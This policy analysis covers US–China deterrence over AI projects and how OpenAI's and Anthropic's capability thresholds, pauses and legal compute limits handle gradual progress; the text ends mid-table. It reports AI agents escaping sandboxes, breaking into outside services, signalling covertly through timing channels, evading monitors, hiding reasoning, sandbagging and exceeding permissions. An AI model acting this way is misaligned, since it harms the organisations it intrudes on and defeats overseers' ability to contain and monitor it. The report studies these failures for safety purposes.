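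The risk of nuclear escalation, the harm to trade and the lack of any precedent for bombing a laboratory all raise r, the cost of retaliating. A lower rung on the escalation ladder reduces r, but usually reduces v as well. Saved copies of models, spare data centres and published research also lower v, and they accumulate over time. If v for strikes had fallen from 0.6 to 0.3 by the time the evidence was strong, a strike would be worthwhile only for a rival almost certain of the decisive loss. With v at 0.2, a strike would never be worthwhile, since it would prevent an expected loss of only about 200, which is less than the r of 300.

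If Mazarr's dispersed data centres were already in place, neither side would gain by striking. Building them is riskier, because a rival that sees its chance of a successful strike falling has a reason to attack before the work is done. Hendrycks and colleagues want an understanding that neither side will fortify, for a similar reason.

### When both sides are advancing and watching

The United States and China are each both taker and rival in AI. A state that sabotages its rival's project puts its own at risk. In the example, suppose the rival retaliates in kind and the saboteur loses another 20. Its total loss from covert sabotage rises from 5 to 25, so sabotage is worthwhile only when the chance of a decisive loss reaches about 25 per cent. Having its own project therefore makes a state more tolerant of its rival's.

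The greatest danger may come from a state without a strong AI industry, which has less to lose and no way to match its rivals' steps. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack AI projects, and Hendrycks and Khoja say that such a state might even prefer preventive war.

A state that is advancing also has a reason to be vague about its red line, because its rival can apply the same line to it. If the United States declared that it would sabotage any project in which AI did most of the research, China could point to Anthropic as such a project. The leading state will want a line that it has not yet reached, while the follower will want one just ahead of its own position. Because each knows its own intentions better than the other's, it is likely to see its own steps as precautions and its rival's as a bid for dominance. If neither responds to the other's steps, both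 could reach recursive self-improvement without either having decided that it was safe.

The rule also leaves out the possibility that a state afraid of losing control of its own AI might welcome a rival's threat as an excuse to slow down. Delaney notes that if China were worried enough to attack American projects, it would probably also accept limits on its own projects. The threat would then serve mainly to start a negotiation.

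### What Washington and Beijing have said

Neither government appears to have publicly threatened to sabotage the other's AI projects or named a level of capability it would not accept. Their talks in 2026 were mostly about accidents, misuse and the military use of AI.

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Before the Washington meeting, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). By China's account, Xi proposed that the two countries continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). Trump and Xi then agreed to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents to each other and what the White House calls a Super Intelligence Dialogue. "Super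 Intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. If they do, each government will get a little of the information that Arnold thinks it lacks.

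At Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi again called for AI to remain under human control. Trump told the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The next day Bessent said on CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA notes that neither side mentioned this agreement in its written statements after the talks. The agreement restricts how armies use AI but leaves both countries free to build more capable systems.

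Chip controls come closest to a policy of resisting small steps. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that three days before the Shenzhen meeting the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. In Maass's terms, chip controls are a response with a low r. They slow every Chinese step a little without requiring the United States to decide which one would justify an attack. They don't slow American steps, which are the ones a Chinese government would worry about.

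American policy, which combines talks with a determination to stay ahead, has so far been closer to Mazarr's plan than to MAIM, although neither side has promised not to attack the other's AI projects. Public statements can't rule out espionage or secret sabotage, which are the first steps both sides would take under MAIM. The two presidents planned to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. In November they had not yet settled the details of the incident channel, which would be used to report accidents but not progress on ordinary models.

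## How AI developers approach their own danger thresholds

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has publicly named a level of AI capability that it would not accept, but the leading developers have named several. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability that a developer describes in its safety policy and ties to promised safeguards. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each reached such a threshold through a series of ordinary releases.

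### OpenAI's two cyber thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the second version of a policy first published in December 2023. OpenAI uses it to track AI abilities that could cause *severe harm*, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The policy covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical.

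In cybersecurity, a model is rated High if it removes the bottlenecks that now limit large-scale attacks, for example by carrying out whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is rated Critical if it can find and build working *zero-day exploits* (attacks on flaws the software's makers don't yet know about) in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can invent and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

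When a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold, the company must protect it from theft, guard against misuse before releasing it, and guard against the model's own misbehaviour before using it on a large scale internally. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI has promised to "halt further development" until it has specified suitable safeguards. As of April 2025, it hadn't specified them, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

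| 2026 | Designation | What the framework required | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | GPT-5.3-Codex treated as High | High safeguards before release | trained refusals, sent suspicious traffic to a weaker model |
| 7 August | Critical not ruled out for Astra | extra safeguards during development | paused the Astra work that fell short of new controls |
| 1 September | Astra declared Critical | a halt until Critical safeguards existed | announced that its safeguards were sufficient |
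| 3 September | Astra released | safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | released it broadly, but limited its advanced cyber features to testers |
| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber rated Critical | the same | released it to a small group of vetted customers |

### The approach to High

OpenAI measures hacking skill partly with *capture-the-flag* contests, where players break into a system to find hidden text. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*, GPT-5 scored 27 per cent in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent in November. OpenAI rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below its High threshold but expected other models to reach it "in the near future". It then rated GPT-5.2-Codex below High as well.

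OpenAI was no longer sure that its next model, GPT-5.3-Codex, fell below its danger threshold for cyber capabilities. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and doing so consistently. OpenAI had one test for each skill. Earlier models had failed at least one test, and GPT-5.2-Codex had failed the one for consistency, but GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three.

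In OpenAI's comparison, GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than its predecessor at capture-the-flag and only slightly better on CVE-Bench, the test of consistency, where it scored 90 per cent against 87.

OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model was High, and applied the High safeguards as a precaution. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first model "that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). According to *Cyber Safety*, an OpenAI page for developers, the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as those to steal credentials, and used automatic monitors to send high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI expected this to affect very little traffic.

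OpenAI applied safeguards without waiting for proof that its model had crossed the danger threshold. This is a sensible approach when nobody can locate the threshold exactly, and OpenAI could take it because the safeguards were a small burden.

### Astra and Critical

On the night of 6 August, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. It published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the next day. The company paused the internal Astra work that didn't yet meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use in which Astra acted through tools. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would also slow the model's development until the right safeguards were ready.

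In February, a finding of "cannot rule out" was enough for OpenAI to apply everything it had promised for High. In August, the same finding did not lead to the full halt it had promised for Critical. The framework's text allows this, because the halt applies to a model that has reached the threshold and OpenAI had said only that Astra might have. But the February precaution affected a small share of customer traffic, while a halt would have stopped the company's main project, and OpenAI asked for more proof before taking the more disruptive step.

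OpenAI had the proof by 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that Astra had met the threshold. The model had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, and also found and used two previously unreported flaws. In sessions led by experts, it took over a computer through a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

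By then OpenAI was already training at full scale again. It had restarted its largest run on 28 August, four days before it declared Critical. It held that the new safeguards were in place and removed the need for a halt. In 2025 it had expected to update its framework first, but it had not done so. It promised a revision on 18 August, its 1 September announcement still linked to the April 2025 version, and it was still working on a new one at the end of September. OpenAI therefore wrote the standard for Critical in the same few weeks as it judged that Astra met it.

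In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, published when the 2025 version appeared, AI Lab Watch welcomed the framework's attention to misbehaviour by models used inside the company. It also complained that OpenAI had not worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities, and said the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it did not specify how sure the company had to be of its safeguards.

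The safeguards did improve. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of disguised requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also put monitors on every session in which customers let the model use tools, though Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that the monitors could interrupt legitimate work unrelated to security.

Monitoring became harder at the same time. The monitors rely partly on the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls this text better than Sol does and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to evade the internal monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

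Access has since widened in steps. On 5 November, OpenAI gave a few customers GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, and opened the older GPT-5.6 Cyber to everyone approved for Daybreak Red, its programme for authorised security work. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the company planned to offer GPT-6 Cyber to everyone in that programme within weeks. OpenAI said GPT-6 Cyber had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown.

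### How a developer rules a threshold out

OpenAI sets a score in advance for each automated test, and a model that scores below it is probably under the danger threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which can accept them, order a deeper study, or recommend new safeguards. The panel uses "holistic judgment". OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

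The February tests worked by elimination. If every severe attack takes three skills, a model that lacks one of them can't be High, but having all three doesn't make it High. OpenAI noted that capture-the-flag contests follow scripted paths, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the simulated network in the third test has no defenders. A high score could therefore show only that OpenAI could no longer use these tests to rule out the threshold.

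Ruling out a dangerous capability also depends on the model doing its best in tests. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what users may later get out of a model, since tools and prompts keep improving. A model might also hold back deliberately, and Astra could do so undetected when testers instructed it to. OpenAI has no evidence that Astra does this unprompted, but a low score from a model with this ability is weaker evidence than low scores used to be.

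Once a model gets nearly everything right on a test, as Astra did on ExploitBench, the test can't show how far the model is above the danger threshold or detect the next improvement, so people have to judge. This was fairly easy for Astra because the experts only had to recognise a working attack. Judging that a model can't do something is much harder, because no demonstration would settle it.

Anthropic had to make that harder judgement earlier. When it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, most of its automatic tests of research ability were already too easy for the model. To decide whether the model could do the job of an entry-level researcher, an earlier threshold in its policy, the company relied partly on a survey of 16 staff members. None of them thought the model could replace such a researcher within three months, even with better tools. They knew the model well, but they worked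 for the company that wanted to sell it, and a survey that small can't measure a slight change from one model to the next.

Some changes may never reach a panel. Under OpenAI's framework, a fine-tuned version of a model that was below High ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to think its abilities have risen significantly. Between full assessments, this rule uses a rolling baseline, comparing each version with the one before it, so small gains can add up. If High stands at 100, the original model scored 95 and each update adds 2, the third update crosses the line, though none of the three looks significant. OpenAI does test every new frontier model it plans to release, so this gap lasts only until the next full assessment.

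### Anthropic's test of a doubled pace

A model reaches Anthropic's AI research threshold by causing a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress, regardless of how skilled the model is. Several other measures climbed steeply while the company still placed its models below that threshold.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code written by Claude | low single digits before February 2025 | over 80% in May 2026 |
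| AI research work that Claude "leads" | under 1% in February 2026 | 26% in August 2026 |
| Speed-up, in Anthropic's public statement | | "not yet by a factor of 2" in August 2026 |

The code figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), and the share of work that Claude "leads" comes from a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading, and people still supervised that work.

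These figures are consistent. Suppose a research project takes 100 days: 40 writing code, 40 waiting for experiments to run on a limited supply of chips, and 20 deciding what to try and interpreting the results.

| What AI speeds up | Days needed | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 100 | 1.0 |
| coding, tenfold | 64 | 1.6 |
| also deciding and interpreting, twofold | 54 | 1.9 |
| also experiments, so that they need a fifth less time | 46 | 2.2 |

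If AI wrote all the code instantly, the project would still take 60 days, so the share of code that Claude writes could reach 100 per cent without the pace doubling. The move from 1.9 to 2.2 comes from a fairly modest improvement in running experiments, which would not change the share of code that Claude writes. Anyone watching that share could therefore be alarmed too early and then miss the point at which the pace doubles.

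The word "sustained" in Anthropic's threshold adds a further delay. If a company waits for six months of doubled pace before accepting that it has crossed the threshold, it makes a year's worth of ordinary progress in the meantime. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is much higher, and a company could meet Anthropic's test while still far from it. One way to reach Critical is to make a major improvement between models in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, "sustainably for several months". Three months at that pace would bring fifteen months of 2024-style progress. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. Its High threshold is lower and requires a model as useful to every OpenAI researcher as a very good mid-career engineer.

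Anthropic ended the wait by declaring the threshold met based on what it expected from later models. This resembles OpenAI's precaution in February and avoids the delay. But in August, Anthropic had already privately estimated that a factor above 2 was plausible. OpenAI's February standard, which counts a threshold as crossed when nobody can rule that out, would have required Anthropic to act by August.

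### Changes to the lines

Both companies rewrote their policies as their models approached the thresholds. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped its "low" and "medium" levels and stopped tracking persuasion, which it no longer thought could cause severe harm as it defines the term. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously refused to release any model above "medium risk" and would now release high-risk ones with suitable precautions. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the old rule applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, while the new thresholds apply to what a model can do before them. A dangerous model with strong safeguards could have passed under either rule. Still, outsiders have lost a simple limit they could hold the company to, and must now trust its assessment of its own safeguards.

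Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for the models it was training. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Instead of the pledge, it publishes plans for its safety work and regular reports on risk.

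Anthropic argued that a developer who pauses alone leaves those with the weakest protections to set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training while its competitors raced ahead. But Chris Painter of METR told TIME he worried that, without limits that can halt development when a model reaches them, danger might build up slowly without any single moment that sets off an alarm.

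Kaplan's argument is strong if a pause would only change who is in front. But the exception in the new policy is likely to apply most of the time, because the leading developers overtake each other every few months and any of them can usually say it lacks a significant lead. A pledge to pause that applies only to a clear leader gives little protection in a close race, when companies are under the most pressure to cut corners.

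### Arguments from marginal risk

OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the release, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and stay more protective than the other developer.

The reasoning behind this concerns *marginal risk*, the risk a new model adds beyond that of existing models. If criminals can use a rival's unguarded model, OpenAI's refusals stop few attacks and inconvenience its own customers.

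Each developer can be right that its own release adds little risk, even when the releases together add a lot. Suppose either of two companies would cause an expected harm of 100 by releasing a model without safeguards, and both together would cause 110, because attackers gain little from a second model. If each expects the other to release anyway, each can honestly estimate that its own release adds only 10. If both then release, the expected harm is 110.

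OpenAI's conditions prevent some of this. The company may respond only to a release that has already happened. And if two developers each promise to stay more protective than the other, the more careful one can lower its safeguards only to just above its rival's level, so they can't keep undercutting each other. But that level drops again whenever a less careful developer catches up, and the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only about four months.

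OpenAI justified releasing Astra by arguing that its safeguards were sufficient, not by using this exception. But the Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk from other developers' models whenever it judges whether safeguards suffice. Marginal reasoning can therefore influence an ordinary decision even when none of the four conditions applies.

### The developers' case for small steps

Developers have a reason for moving gradually that is unrelated to avoiding resistance. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), Sam Altman argued that releasing a succession of stronger systems gives people and institutions time to adapt, and leaves developers with fewer situations in which they have only one chance to get things right. OpenAI calls this *iterative deployment*. On this view, it is more dangerous to build in secret and then release a system far more capable than any that people have dealt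 with before.

Increasing a model's ability in small steps limits harm most when faults appear early. Suppose a model has a hidden fault that does harm in proportion to the model's ability, and the developer fixes it as soon as it causes trouble. If ability rises to 100 in ten equal steps, a fault that appears at once does 10 units of harm, compared with 100 if ability rises in a single jump. If the fault appears only above 75, the small steps reduce the harm only from 100 to 80.

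OpenAI's cyber safeguards are good evidence that it can work. The company strengthened them with every launch after February, drawing on attacks that testers had found on earlier models. By the time it had a Critical model, it had been running protections for High ones for six months. Feedback can also loosen restrictions. OpenAI first offered its coding agent, Codex, in the cloud with no internet access, which protected it from malicious instructions on web pages. Users said they understood the risk and wanted the choice, so OpenAI let them turn on access for each project.

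Iterative deployment assumes that people can recover from the harm that reveals a fault, an assumption that becomes less safe near a threshold. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. By that definition, nobody could learn in time from the harms OpenAI's thresholds are meant to prevent. Small steps can help a developer prepare safeguards against these harms, but the developer can't test those safeguards by letting them fail.

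The other assumption is that faults will appear in public use, where outsiders can find them. But companies use and test models internally first, often without the protections they give customers. In July, OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking skill in a supposedly isolated environment, without the usual guardrails, when they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that they also got into four other services. OpenAI later concluded that its customer safeguards at the time, which months of careful public releases had improved, would have prevented the incident.

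The High rules didn't clearly cover this situation either. They required safeguards against a misbehaving model before large-scale internal deployment, and a test is arguably not a deployment. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and its main training runs, and did not monitor all other work in which models used tools.

There had been a smaller warning a few days earlier, in early July, when the agents' activity caused an outage on an internal system where they had been leaving messages for one another. For a short time, OpenAI treated this as an ordinary outage. Its security team opened an incident, closed the route it had found and rebuilt the system, and the cyber tests resumed.

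### What made them stop

| 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | For how long | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | internal runs that could execute code or reach the internet | restored case by case | the Hugging Face break-in |
| August | the final stages of training for models it planned to release | two weeks, with the largest run held until 28 August | the break-in and the first evidence that Astra might be Critical |
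| September | training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days | a model's escape from its training environment |
| September | the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | shelved | internal tests of whether it stayed within its instructions |

Forlini described the August pause as the first time OpenAI had halted parts of AI development over safety concerns. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. According to a post of 31 August, the company had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

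Developers do pause, but it is less clear that their thresholds cause the pauses. The July and September pauses followed incidents. The August pause had two possible causes, the break-in and the evidence about Astra, and OpenAI gave more than one account of it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both, along with the speed of the company's own research. OpenAI staff told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Two weeks later the company wrote that it had paused after the incident to strengthen its training systems.

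On 7 August, OpenAI responded to a finding about Astra, not to anything Astra had done, which makes this the best test of what a threshold does by itself. OpenAI paused only the work that didn't meet the new controls. The High designation in February hadn't led to a pause, and the framework didn't call for one.

Developers can act on an incident more easily than on a test score. Scores rise a few points at a time, and somebody can always ask why the developer should act on this model and not the last one. A break-in happens on a particular day to a particular victim, who will want an explanation. Rather like the soldiers in Altman's tripwires, it turns a gradual approach into an event that nobody can call minor. But a developer that waits for incidents is relying on the first serious one being survivable.

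The best counterexample is OpenAI's shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had put it off because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its permissions. The company seems to have acted on a test result before any customer was harmed, although the test measured the model's conduct, not its ability. No threshold in the framework directly covers such conduct. Epoch has since tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the decision held back one model but did not end the series.

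The pauses were also short. At the recent pace of Epoch's index, two weeks of progress adds about half a point, roughly a quarter of the gain from a typical new record. Still, OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, told reporters it was important to start building tools for companies and countries to coordinate such pacing. That probably means OpenAI is unwilling to slow down much further alone.

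### From fewer connections to none

The September escape showed that the first repairs had not fully worked. On 20 September an internal research model stuck on a search task used a configuration error to reach the internet, where it consulted a public chatbot. Under the procedure OpenAI had announced in August, staff had to pause a run unless they could show within 30 minutes that an alert was a false alarm. According to Infobae's *OpenAI dejará de entrenar su IA con acceso a internet* (2026), monitors noticed the escape within 15 minutes, but the run went on for two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch had failed.

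After July, OpenAI cut back the connections its models could use during training but kept some for measurement, logging and signing in. During the September pause, it had its own agents attack these defences, and they found flaws in "almost every one" of the remaining services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Some agents escaped from their virtual machines. Others passed information to agents they were not supposed to contact, by timing the processor's memory reads.

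Training resumed on 1 October, and OpenAI now trains its most capable models without internet access, using a stored copy of web pages instead. Anthropic had made a similar change two weeks before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI's precautions also advanced in steps, since it first removed the connections that had already gone wrong and removed the rest only after a second escape.

Two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reported on 22 October that agents could have used one flaw to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards on its products, but they had not checked the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

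OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any major run of *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Ideally this documentation would amount to a *safety case*, the kind of evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear power. The people who want to continue would then have to show that it is safe, whereas NASA expected the engineers who doubted the Challenger launch to show that it was unsafe. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

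OpenAI's most recent account of its approach, *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November), sets out separate protections for models in research, models used inside the company, and models available to customers. The main protection in research is to keep models in isolated environments. This isolation failed in July and again in September.

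## Rules meant to catch slow accumulation

OpenAI's isolation of its models failed because agents found ways out. A rule can also fail while everyone obeys it, if it permits a series of small steps that add up to more than its authors would have allowed in a single step. Whether this can happen depends largely on what the rule measures and what it compares that measurement with.

### Testing at fixed intervals

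The earliest company policies limited how much a model's effective compute could grow before the developer tested it again. A developer that uses twice as many operations and gets 1.5 times as much from each has tripled its effective compute.

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It would also test every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. The tests were meant to give a warning while a model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the level of concern. In the worst case, a model falls just short of triggering the warning at one test and its effective compute grows fourfold before the next, which leaves it a factor of 1.5 below that level.

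The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, aimed for a test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. Its warning was also meant to come a sixfold increase before the critical level, so a model that just missed the warning at one test could reach the critical level by the next. OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, published in December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled.

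A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) can be used to convert these multiples into time. In its example, computing power triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that pace, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months, and the margin of 1.5 lasts about two months. If progress doubles in speed, both periods halve, so tests scheduled by effective compute come twice as often. If tests were instead held every three months, the increase between them would rise from 1.7-fold to threefold.

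### Two threefold increases

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, required a full assessment of a model if its effective compute had risen at least fourfold or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. An earlier version had the same fourfold trigger but a three-month limit. Below both limits, the policy said, "no further testing is necessary", although the officer in charge could still order an assessment.

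Suppose the company fully assesses model A, and each later model has three times the effective compute of the one before.

| Model | Effective compute | Compared with the previous model | Compared with the last model fully assessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | | fully assessed |
| B | 3 | 3 times: no assessment | 3 times: no assessment |
| C | 9 | 3 times: no assessment | 9 times: full assessment |
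| D | 27 | 3 times: no assessment | 3 times: no assessment |
| E | 81 | 3 times: no assessment | 9 times: full assessment |

If each model is compared only with the one before it, no model after A gets a full assessment, even when effective compute has grown 81-fold. Version 2.2 avoids this by comparing each model with the last one that had a comprehensive assessment.

Even with the right baseline, Model C could already be past the level of concern when its assessment begins if A only just missed the warning, because C is at nine times A's level and the buffer is only sixfold. The 2023 policy addressed this by requiring tests during training, so the company would have tested C when it reached four times A's level.

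Effective compute also misses gains that come after training, such as GPT-6 Astra's improvement on ARC-AGI-3 with better software. Anthropic admitted in its 2025 policy that it could not measure such gains precisely, so it used the six-month limit for them. That limit worked only if somebody checked whether it had passed, and Anthropic said just that it would check "routinely".

### What later versions kept

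Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and the riskier internal ones. Between reports, it will publish an extra analysis if it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The policy gives no number for "significantly", so whether a model qualifies is a matter of judgement.

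It also counts a *system card*, the document released with a new model, as a public analysis. If each card covers the relevant risks, the baseline moves up with every release, and a series of slightly better models may never require the extra analysis. The Risk Report guards against this because it is due whether or not anyone thinks a model has changed much. It must also assess the *absolute* risk that remains after safeguards. If the company justifies continuing mainly by pointing to risks that other developers' models already pose, its board and an independent trust must approve the report.

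Google DeepMind has moved towards earlier warnings. Version 2.0 of its framework used alert thresholds that led to a response plan. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of the latest version, the company has added Tracked Capability Levels, which call for assessment and safeguards once a risk is significant but not yet critical. This lower threshold leaves less room for small gains to build up unnoticed, although a model can still advance undetected between the two levels if the tests are too coarse. OpenAI's 2025 framework ties full testing to the frontier models the company plans to release.

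Anthropic's threshold for AI research has a better baseline than any of these intervals. Models meet it if they could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if they double the pace of progress relative to what Anthropic would expect *without* much help from AI. If growth would normally be ninefold in a year, doubling the pace would fit two years of progress into one, for 81-fold growth.

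If AI makes research 20 per cent faster every six months, each half-year looks only slightly faster than the last. After two years, though, research is 2.07 times as fast as it was originally, which meets the threshold. This is hard to check because nobody can observe the original pace once AI is doing much of the work. METR's estimate for Anthropic already depends on whether growth before October 2025 was unusually slow.

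### Counting operations in law

Laws have mostly relied on the number of operations used in training, without adjusting for better algorithms. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has the most advanced capabilities, and so poses a "systemic risk", once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations in total. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The developer can argue that its model doesn't belong in the category. These duties have applied since August 2025.

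The count is cumulative, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by dividing the work. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat everything a developer does to a model after its main training run as part of the same model. Suppose the main run takes 8 × 10²⁴ operations and two later rounds of training take 1.5 × 10²⁴ each. Neither round is large, but the second brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold.

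The rule for companies that modify somebody else's model is weaker. Under the same guidelines, such a company becomes responsible for the model as a new provider only if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. Suppose a model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and three companies in turn each add 0.9 × 10²⁵. Each addition is 30 per cent of the original, so on a plain reading none of the three becomes a provider, although together they have added 90 per cent. The original developer keeps its duties but may not know about the later changes.

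A fixed threshold for training operations also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, cites an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given ability fall threefold each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model that once took 10²⁵ operations with about 1.1 × 10²⁴ two years later. The Commission can change the threshold, but it would have to keep lowering it to cover the same level of ability. Above 10²⁵, the law sets no further threshold and relies on the developer's own assessments, so a model trained with 10²⁷ operations falls into the same legal category as one trained with just over 10²⁵.

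### State disclosure laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and, like the European rule, counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Developers above that threshold that have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and report on the risks of a new or "substantially modified" frontier model before releasing it. They have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

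A developer could improve a model many times without any one change seeming substantial. The law's better protection against this is that large developers normally have to send the state a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks of models they use internally. The summary is due even if nothing notable has happened, and it covers models the public has never seen. But the developer writes it, and the law doesn't require an outside audit.

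New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives its effective date as 1 January 2027. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. This deadline helps with sudden events, but a gradual rise in capability produces no incident to report until something goes wrong.

### Early lines on chips and computing power

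MIRI wants to replace MAIM's red line with limits on things inspectors can count. Under its draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits AI training worldwide.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| below 10²² operations | no approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | allowed with approval and monitoring |
| above 10²⁴ | banned |

The agreement would allow more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, to be kept together only at a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The upper limit on training is deliberately low. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and the agreement would ban a repeat of that training. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and that setting the limit too high would do far more harm than setting it too low.

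Small steps could still stay within a limit on chips if algorithms kept improving. If each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, sixteen of them need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, which is a long time to hide a project. The table shows how this changes if the number of operations needed for the same ability falls by two-thirds each year.

| Years of algorithmic progress | Operations needed | Time on 16 chips |
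|---|---|---|
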